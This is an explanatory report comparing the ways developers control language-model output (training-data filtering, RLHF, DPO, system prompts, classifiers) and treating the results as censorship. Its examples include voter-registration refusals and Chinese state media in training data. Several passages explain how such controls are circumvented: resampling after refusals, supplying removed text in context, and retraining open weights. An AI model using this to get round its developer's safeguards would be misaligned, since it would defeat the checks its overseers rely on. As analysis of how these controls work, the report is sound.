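# Methods for controlling what language models say: cost, efficacy, adaptability, transparency and circumvention

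## Where a model's answers can be controlled, and how the methods are compared

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are built around a large language model, a computer program that produces text. The companies that build them decide, within limits, what the chatbots will and won't say. They can do this at four points: in the text the model learns from, in the later training that turns it into an assistant, in the instructions that accompany each conversation, and in separate checks on the questions and answers. Their aims range from withholding bomb-making instructions to obeying a government's list of forbidden subjects, but the techniques are largely the same.

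In their essay *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel distinguish these techniques by cost, efficacy, adaptability, transparency and circumvention. Anyone judging whether a control is censorship needs to know something about all five, because they determine how much a company can suppress, how quickly, and whether outsiders would notice.

### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

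P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is given the text "To register to vote, contact your". It might assign a probability of 0.40 to "county", 0.30 to "local" and 0.20 to "state", with the remaining 0.10 spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). If the software always picks the most likely token, the same question gets the same answer each time. Most products instead pick tokens at random, weighted by these probabilities or an adjusted version of them, so answers vary. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees.

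If training raises the probability that a model opens its answer with "I'm sorry" from 0.01 to 0.90, about nine in ten answers will begin that way. Most of those will continue as refusals, because each token depends on the ones before it. The remaining tenth may answer the question in full. One refusal therefore proves little about a model, and testers have to ask the same question many times.

### From raw text to a product

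Developers first collect text from across the internet and remove duplicates, junk and unwanted material. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts each next token in this text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Mathematically, the algorithm minimises the average of −log P(next token). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

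The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question about voter registration, it might answer, or it might add five more questions, as if completing a list on a web page. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model good example answers to sample requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers convert those preferences into a reward signal, then train the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

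Post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues against seeing it as a restraint added to a neutral model. The base model was not neutral either, because its training text had omissions and biases.

After training, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The provider, or another company building on the model, then adds the run-time parts. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message to instruct the model. A filter is a keyword list or a separate classifier that checks the question or the answer and can block it. Many products also search the web and insert what they find into the model's input. Users interact only with the resulting system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content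 processing.

### One question at the four points

When someone in Michigan asks a chatbot "How do I register to vote?", the right answer depends on their state, and parts of it change with every election.

A developer can first control a model's answers before training, by choosing the training data. Leaving out the websites of election offices, or everything about voting, could produce a model that knows little about the procedure. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in the position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe such changes as fundamental because a model cannot generate information absent from its pretraining unless later training or the text of the conversation supplies it. That exception matters a great deal for this question, because a chatbot with web search can bring Michigan's own page into the conversation, whatever its training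 data left out.

In post-training, the developer could reward the model for giving the steps to register to vote, for declining to answer, or for only naming the state's election office. This training may also affect answers the developer didn't mean to change. For example, a model that has learned to decline questions about registration might also decline one about the history of voting rights.

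A sentence in a system prompt can achieve much the same. Wang and Göksel report that in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse "general requests about voting", listing registration as one example. In *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, OpenAI (2024) reports that ChatGPT referred people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State, in roughly 1 million responses in the month before the election. The two accounts are compatible if ChatGPT typically declined to explain the procedure and named the site, but OpenAI's post did not disclose the instruction to refuse.

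OpenAI has since reversed the policy. An October 2026 update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a live integration with Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials. ChatGPT now shows registration rules and deadlines directly, with links to official sources.

A product could show a fixed message in place of the model's answer whenever a filter matched the words "register to vote", or a classifier detected the subject however the user phrased it. Google's AI answers changed in a similar way, although outsiders cannot tell which mechanism was responsible. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google on voters' questions in two rounds. In late January 2026 Google's answers averaged 224.5 words. From about 2 February many election questions returned only a list of links, while spot checks on other subjects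 still produced written summaries. Before the change 55.6% of Google's answers mentioned the state's official election site; none of the links-only answers did, though the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. When the researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, it cited accuracy, publishers' concerns and revenue, but a model's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence.

### Ignorance, refusal, deflection and slant

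The person in Michigan might not get a useful answer because the model lacks the information and responds vaguely or makes something up. The model might also openly refuse, or deflect with a paragraph on the importance of voting without explaining the procedure. Or it might slant its answer, for instance by dwelling on the penalties for false registration without mentioning that people can register online.

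A chatbot that claims to have no information about voter registration may really lack it or may have picked up the phrase in post-training, and telling which takes some care. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for responses in which a model justifies non-compliance by claiming to lack the capability. The researchers sorted 3,200 responses that 16 models gave to harmful requests. They judged compliance by what each response delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to answer and then don't.

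The form of a refusal gives some indication of its source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They classed 3.3% of the 156,486 responses as refusals and, separately, 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning answers that did not match a reference article. They attribute error messages and canned replies that recur word for word across different questions to filters, and refusals that the model composes afresh to post-training. These inferences are reasonable but not proven, because a system prompt can also produce a freshly worded refusal, and post-training can teach a stock phrase.

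A test that searches for phrases such as "I can't" easily misses deflection. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a type of response that seems to comply because it offers general information and shows no sign of refusal, but the information is of no practical use.

Slant is harder still, because the tester needs some standard of what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as that standard. If enough models mention a fact, such as accusations of genocide against Stalin, its absence from another model's answer counts as an omission. The method misses anything that all the models leave out, and it also picks up omissions that nobody intended. The States United study has a likely example of an unintended omission. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in 88.9% of cases, but most of the problem came from Arizona, which had at least nine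 declared candidates and was still receiving filings. Out-of-date retrieval explains this better than deliberate suppression does.

### The five measures

The costs of a control arise at different times. Training requires computing and labour before release, measured in chip-hours and in the hours worked by engineers and annotators. A filter adds computing to every message it checks, and often a measurable delay. The least visible cost is lost usefulness, which testers estimate by running the same ordinary tasks with and without the control. Because some costs recur with use, a method that is cheap to install may become expensive over a billion conversations.

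Efficacy, the amount of targeted content a method keeps out set against the permitted content it also keeps out, needs two rates:

- stopped targets = targeted requests stopped ÷ all targeted requests
- over-refusal = permitted requests stopped ÷ all permitted requests

Comparing methods requires both the share of targeted requests each one blocks and the share of allowed requests it blocks by mistake. Either figure alone is of little use, since a chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the first. Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can mean a large number of them. If a filter receives a million questions, of which 10,000 are targets, and stops 95% of the targets and 2% of the rest, it will block 9,500 requests as intended and 19,800 by mistake. About two-thirds of the requests it blocks would then be ones the policy allows.

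Both rates depend on how the requests and responses are classified. At scale, another language model usually does the classifying, and researchers check its labels against human ones. Li and colleagues used a judge model that agreed with their human coders on 95 of 100 responses about whether the tested model had complied. The rates also don't measure whether the policy itself is a good one, so under the 2024 instruction a refusal to explain voter registration counted as a success.

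Adaptability is how much time and work it takes to turn a change of policy into a change in the model's behaviour. The company can measure this from its own records. Outsiders have to repeat the same questions every day, which is how States United dated Google's change to within a few days and saw written summaries return briefly later in February. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, adaptability largely ends at release, because the developer can publish a new version but cannot recall the old copies.

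Transparency is how much a person outside the company can learn about a control. An outsider may know that a control exists but not what it targets, or know the target but not the wording. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025 and found that six came with at least brief documentation of data curation. In some cases the documentation was only one to three sentences long, enough to show that the developer had filtered the data but little about what it had removed.

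Circumvention means obtaining the suppressed answer despite the control. Controls can be compared by how much access, skill and effort circumvention takes, and how often it works. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high.

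Wang and Göksel have published a comparison of the methods along roughly these lines, as have Ball and Hackemann, but neither comparison includes both efficacy rates for each method.

### Levels of access

How much an outsider can see, and how easily a user can get around a control, depends on how the company provides the model. Most people use a chat app to reach a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Programmers can also send requests to a hosted model from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Open-weight models run on the user's own machine.

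| Level of access | What the user can inspect | Controls in force | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Questions and answers | Training data, post-training, the provider's system prompt and filters | The wording of the question |
| API | Questions, answers and error messages | Training data, post-training and any filters the provider keeps on | The system prompt, sometimes filter settings, sometimes further training |
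| Downloaded weights | The weights and the probability of every token | Training data and post-training | Everything at run time, and the weights themselves |

The difference between the first two rows can affect research results. An existing set of responses from Google's Gemini had been collected through the API with all adjustable safety filters off, so Noels and colleagues reran the questions at the default settings to approximate what app users would see. A study that tests only the API may miss controls that apply to the general public.

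Auditors have their own terms for these levels of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines black-box access as access to inputs, outputs and observable behaviour only. Grey-box access adds system prompts and logs, and is what a business usually has when it deploys another company's model. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the process that produced them, and normally only the developer has it. Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

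Downloaded weights fall in between. Their owner can examine and retrain the model, but developers of open-weight models rarely release the training data, so the owner usually cannot examine the earliest of the four controls. The owner can, however, compare the model with its hosted version. If a chat app refuses a question that the same model answers on a private computer, the refusal came from a run-time control. Lin makes this point with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose political censorship is partly in the weights and partly in the official app's filters. Researchers could study this division because the weights are public, but in closed models they cannot tell the two kinds of control apart.

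### A working definition of censorship

In this report, censorship means the deliberate suppression of content by a state or a company, whether or not it is justified. This follows Wang and Göksel, who hold that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable". Other writers dispute so broad a use of the word, but it usefully separates the factual question of whether someone chose to suppress something from the moral question of whether they should have.

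The definition requires intention, which is the hardest part to establish from outside. Noels and colleagues begin with a similar definition but drop this requirement in their measurements because they often cannot assess it. A model's ignorance of a subject counts if its developer removed the relevant pages, but not if few people ever wrote about the subject. Over-refusal doesn't count either, at least until the company learns of the error and decides to leave it in place, even though the user loses the same answer either way. A slanted answer counts to the extent that someone chose to leave things out. If the developer instead trains a model to distort facts, Ball and Hackemann call this manipulation and treat it as a separate danger.

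By this standard, the 2024 instruction on voter registration was censorship, because a company deliberately withheld an answer that its product could have attempted. The instruction may also have been sensible, because a model could easily give last year's deadline and the official site ChatGPT referred people to was probably a better source.

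## Leaving material out of the training data

To keep a model from learning anything about a subject, a developer can remove the text about it before pretraining. Developers already clean the text they collect, so this only adds a step to an existing process. The hard part is finding the relevant passages without deleting much else.

### How the filtering works

Developers often start from Common Crawl, a free archive of text from more than 250 billion web pages, or from a cleaned version of it. They delete duplicate pages, personal information and boilerplate such as menus, and block whole domains known for adult or unsafe content. Keyword rules catch some of what the domain list misses. Ball and Hackemann give the example of counting "dirty words" to find unlisted adult sites.

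Keywords are imprecise, because a page containing the word "virus" may be about medicine or computer security. Developers therefore also use classifiers, usually small models trained on labelled examples, to score how likely each document is to belong to the unwanted category. They then remove every document that scores above a threshold they choose.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons. To save computation, they checked documents for keywords before using a classifier. They had a language model draw up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A classifier trained on 198,184 examples then reviewed the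 rest. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

In the last stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents. The classifier judged nearly half of those harmless and confirmed the rest, which made up 4.96% of all documents.

The choice of threshold involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents includes 100,000 that describe a certain event (the numbers are invented). A high threshold removes only the documents that the classifier rates as almost certain to describe the event, perhaps 70% of the 100,000 and 0.1% of everything else. That leaves 30,000 descriptions for the model to learn from. A low threshold might remove 98% of those documents and 3% of everything else, which would leave only 2,000 descriptions but also discard about 3 million harmless documents. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases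 the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

Document-level filters are especially likely to miss short passages, because a document mostly about something else gets a low score. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English pages that quoted a few French sentences. They propose scoring individual tokens instead. The developer keeps the document and either skips the flagged tokens when adjusting the model's weights or replaces them with a placeholder. In tests that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, this method damaged neighbouring knowledge less than deleting whole documents did, for the same loss of targeted knowledge. The most aggressive filters still lowered performance on everything.

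A classifier that does well in testing won't necessarily make a good filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it in a two-step filter with a much smaller classifier that had scored 0.94. Models trained on the resulting data answered questions about hazardous subjects slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas the small classifier worked well as a filter alone. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used in testing.

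### Three experiments on hazardous knowledge

All three teams trained models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, and compared the models. They kept the rest of the training as similar as they could, so the experiments give causal evidence about the effects of filtering.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Biology related to weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medicine, as a stand-in for a hazardous field |
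| Model size (number of weights) | 6.9 billion | "Medium", no figure given | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Text removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents | No figure given | 3% to 50% of tokens in the threshold tests |
| Added computing | 0.83% of training, for the classifier | No figure given | A small fraction of pretraining |
| Targeted knowledge | Down to chance on one of two tests | From 33.7% to 30.8% correct, where chance is 25% | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions |
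| Other knowledge | No loss observed outside biology | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology, none in more distant subjects |

The 8.42% in the first column comes from the keyword list alone. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main stage of training they deleted every document with two listed terms. In one version of the final stage they also used the classifier, and replaced the removed documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which may have helped protect the model's general knowledge of biology.

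Anthropic's result looks modest beside the others. Its unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the hazardous questions correctly, only 8.7 percentage points better than guessing. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. Because the unfiltered score was so low, the experiment is a weak test of how much hazardous knowledge filtering can remove.

On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a large model. But their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial models, and they warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

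O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filter's effect would last by training the finished models further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo the post-training methods, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training, and the researchers concede that this "is not a very large amount".

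Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering documents. They compared filtering with a form of post-training meant to erase knowledge, measuring how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing the post-training, and undoing a filter that replaced single tokens with a placeholder took 13 times as much. Both studies found that filtering lasts longer, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain because the studies differ in subject, post-training method and what counted as recovery.

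### Would it work on a political event?

None of the three teams tried to remove a political subject. Chinese developers do filter out politically sensitive text, under rules covered in a later section, but the experiments on hazardous knowledge are only a partial guide to how well that works.

Political events have names, dates and places that a keyword list can match, so Ball and Hackemann consider keyword rules the easier way to remove specific facts or historical events. They consider classifiers the better way to remove viewpoints. A rule that deleted every page containing "Tiananmen" would remove most accounts of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. It would also remove tourist guides to the square and miss a memoir that mentions only "what the army did that June".

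The larger difficulty is that a model needs to learn very little to state a single fact. It can answer that soldiers shot protesters in Beijing after learning one short statement in ordinary words, whereas passing a medical exam requires it to learn a whole field with a specialised vocabulary. That statement also appears in biographies, novels, travel writing and histories of other countries. GPT-2 learned some French from stray quotations, so a larger model may well learn from stray sentences that a massacre took place.

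O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They proposed this distinction to explain why filtering for toxic or harmful text had produced disappointing results elsewhere. For example, they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, a project that filters unsafe web text, rewrites some of it as safer material and adds examples of refusals to the pretraining data. The filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

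A famous political event falls between their two categories, because the facts are precise but appear in a great many sources. Filtering would probably remove details, such as the names of victims, more reliably than the knowledge that the event happened. A local protest covered by three newspapers is much closer to the technical case and should be easier to erase. A favourable or hostile attitude to a government is a general tendency, so deleting specific documents is unlikely to control it.

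Leaving material out may also fail to keep a model silent about it, as a censor would want. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were repetitive nonsense and others were fluent but false. One answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer. A model trained without any text about a massacre might likewise generate a denial, an invented massacre or an account of a different event.

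The developer could then train the filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that, after such training, models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models filtered by whole documents learned less well what to refuse, and rejected ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the successful models were distinguishing familiar text from unfamiliar text. If they are right, the benefit may not extend to politics, because a question about soldiers and students contains nothing unfamiliar.

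### When the missing information comes back

Filtering affects only what a model stores in its weights. The model can still answer from a passage that a user or a search tool supplies, just as it can summarise an article published after its training ended. It learns to find answers in text from the rest of the training data, which the filter leaves in place.

O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the question came with the relevant abstract, but a post-training method prevented them from using the abstracts. A developer who wants to block this route therefore needs a second control besides the filter.

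This weakness probably matters even more for political subjects. A model trained without material on a whole scientific field may handle a difficult paper in that field poorly, and Rathi and Radford's models usually misused medical terms even when the terms appeared in the input. But understanding a news report about a protest doesn't require specialist knowledge. If a chatbot can search the open web, leaving an event out of its training data will do little to stop it from describing the event, unless someone also controls the search results.

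Companies might find the weakness useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A biologist could then use information that the public cannot get from the same product. A government could ask for the same arrangement for political information, with officials as the trusted users.

### Training data shaped by governments

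Training data can also be one-sided even if the developer removes nothing. Governments delete some text from the web and publish a great deal of other text, and developers in other countries collect whatever is online.

*The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) presents exploratory findings that suggest online censorship affects language models. Ahmed and Knockel searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325 of them. They also asked language models a small set of questions in Simplified Chinese, used mainly on the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was the same in both scripts, so translation cannot explain differences in the answers. Answers in Simplified characters tended to leave out human rights abuses and territorial disputes, while those in Traditional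 characters were more critical of the government.

In a fuller study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) built a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. They used it to compare models' answers in Simplified and Traditional characters, and found evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model they tested. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. However, writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who use Traditional characters, have political views of their own, so the Traditional answers are not a neutral standard.

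Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to establish the mechanism through six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Five concern China, for which the researchers had two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

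They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The creators of CulturaX had already removed duplicates, but this evidently misses text that other sites have partly copied or reworked. Blocking official sites wouldn't solve the problem either, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain.

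Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the material. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the Chinese web. The companies had probably trained on such text, though the test doesn't show how much of it they used or what effect it had.

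To measure the effect directly, the researchers in the third study continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

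This is the paper's strongest causal evidence, because the researchers chose the documents and could compare the results. It shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of commercial models, whose developers mix the material with trillions of other tokens and do much more post-training. The ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, though less so than the scripted news. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese-language text in general, which reflects Chinese readers' own opinions as well as the censorship of other opinions.

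In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which had been translated into a single language, without knowing which prompt language each answer came from. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

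The researchers changed only the language of the question, so language causes the difference in the answers, but the comparison cannot show that state media are the reason. Chinese writers might view their government more favourably than English-language writers do, or the companies' post-training might work differently in the two languages.

The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about each country in its own language and in English, and had two of the same models judge which answer was more favourable. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers were more favourable to the government relative to the English ones. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison. This evidence is correlational, and countries with little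 press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including how much text their people publish online and how much attention AI companies pay to their languages.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains their combined results. The case for China is fairly strong, because they found the material in training data and showed experimentally that it can have the effect they later observed. For the 37 other countries, they found the pattern but have not traced the mechanism behind it.

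Adding text to the training data doesn't always have the intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing deliberately false documents about hazardous biology into their training data, hoping to suppress the model's knowledge further. It didn't help, and in many cases the model's test scores rose. They suspect that the documents, which were written one at a time, didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a large volume of consistently phrased text in a language that has little other text, which a state propaganda department is well placed to do.

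The state's deletions are censorship under the working definition. A foreign developer that unknowingly trains on what remains has not censored anything, although users may get the same answer as if the developer had.

### Data filtering on the five measures

Filtering requires little extra computing if the developer decides on it before training. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier added less than 1% to the computing used for training, and the finished model needs no extra computing to answer a question. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing needed as very high because they include training the model again. Their rating is right for a company that decides to filter after releasing a model, and retraining a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

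Efficacy is high for narrow technical subjects, at least in small models, and the damage to other knowledge appears slight. The usual two rates don't fit this method well, because filtering training data doesn't block requests. The closest equivalents are the loss of targeted knowledge and the loss of neighbouring knowledge. Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which may miss subtler harm. For well-known political events, efficacy is untested and probably low, though it may be considerable for obscure ones.

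Data filtering is by far the least adaptable of the four methods. To remove a new subject completely, the developer must repeat pretraining, which takes weeks or months, so filtering cannot be used to respond to breaking news. Restoring a subject is easier. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and concluded that a developer could later train the missing material back in at reasonable expense.

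Transparency is poor. Users can infer from a refusal that a rule exists, but a vague or mistaken answer from a filtered model looks like any other gap in its knowledge. Outsiders depend mainly on the developer to disclose what was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how much.

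How hard a data filter is to circumvent depends on the subject and on the user's access. Anyone who has the missing text can paste it into the conversation, and a search tool can supply it to people who don't. Putting the knowledge back into the weights requires a downloadable model, some technical skill and suitable text. For hazardous biology, the text may be the main obstacle, since the documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A few thousand newspaper articles, free to read in most countries, might be enough to restore knowledge of a massacre or a banned political party.

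## Training the model to refuse or to answer in a set way

A developer can leave a subject in the training data and use post-training to stop the model from discussing it. Post-training makes a refusal, or a preferred answer, more likely than what the base model would have written. Because this leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights, it costs much less than repeating pretraining, but someone could still recover the suppressed answer.

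### Learning from example answers

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the training algorithm raises the probability of each token in those answers, much as it did earlier with web pages. To teach a model to refuse questions about voter registration, a developer could include a few hundred such questions, each followed by a refusal.

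*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method on GPT-3 as the first step towards InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and the example answers covered about 13,000 requests. Although more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it involved computer code, InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code.

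Because models generalise in this way, a few thousand examples can govern millions of possible questions. The same tendency causes over-refusal.

### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate model that reads a request and an answer and produces a score. They fitted the scores to the contractors' choices with this formula:

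P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a refusal scores 1 point more than an answer, the reward model predicts that evaluators would prefer the refusal about 73% of the time.

In the last stage the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard enough against it may drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Apart from a term they added to preserve general skills, the training maximises

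average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of log(P_new / P_old) over the answers that the new model gives, and β determines how much it counts. The probabilities that maximise this quantity have an exact form:

P_new(answer | question) ∝ P_old(answer | question) × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

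Suppose a model answers a certain question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, a refusal earns 1 more point than an answer, and β is 0.25. Refusing then has a weight of 0.10 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and answering keeps its weight of 0.90. The total is 6.36, so the new refusal rate is 5.46 / 6.36, or about 86%.

The penalty keeps the refusal rate below 100%. Always refusing would earn 1 point minus a penalty of 0.58, for a total of 0.42. Refusing 86% of the time earns 0.86 points minus a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.46.

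This training makes the unwanted answer rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the formula multiplies the answer's old probability by a positive number. Someone who asks the question ten times would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer can strengthen the training by lowering β. At a β of 0.1, the model would answer only about 0.04% of the time, but its behavior could also change more in ways that the reward model doesn't detect. Real training only approximates these figures because it stops after a limited number of steps.

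Training can also turn a modest majority preference among evaluators into a nearly uniform response to every user. In the example, evaluators favoured the refusal 73% of the time, but the trained model refuses 86% of the time, and almost always if β is 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same formula in reverse. Rearranging it gives

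reward = β × log(P_new / P_old) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out when the developer compares two of them. In the example, the probability of refusing rose from 0.10 to 0.86 and that of answering fell from 0.90 to 0.14. The logarithms of the ratios 0.86/0.10 and 0.14/0.90 differ by about 4, and multiplying by 0.25 gives the original difference in reward of 1 point. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly until the rewards implied by its probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. DPO still needs the evaluators' comparisons, but it saves a good deal of computing and engineering.

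### Starting from written principles

Training on examples and comparisons gives the model thousands of individual judgements based on the developer's policy, but not the policy itself. Other methods use the written policy in training.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning, a model rather than a person uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers. In Anthropic's original experiment, people still judged which answers were helpful, while the model judged which were harmless.

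OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches the content of the policy to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training favours reasoning that recalls the relevant rule and applies it to the request. If a user asks how to register to vote, the model might recall a rule about referring people to official sites and then refer the user to one. Training stores the rule in the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to include it in every conversation. According to Ball and Hackemann, this safety training requires no human-written reasoning or human preferences.

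| Method | Who judges what a good answer is | What the developer must redo when the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People who write example answers to the company's instructions | Replace the examples on the subject and train again |
| RLHF | People who compare answers, and a reward model that imitates them | Rewrite the instructions, collect new comparisons, then retrain the reward model and the language model |
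| DPO | People who compare answers, or a model standing in for them | Collect new comparisons and train again |
| Constitutional AI | The authors of the principles, and a model that applies them | Edit the principles, generate new revisions and comparisons, and train again |
| Deliberative alignment | The authors of the policy, and a model that grades answers by it | Edit the policy, generate new worked examples and train again |

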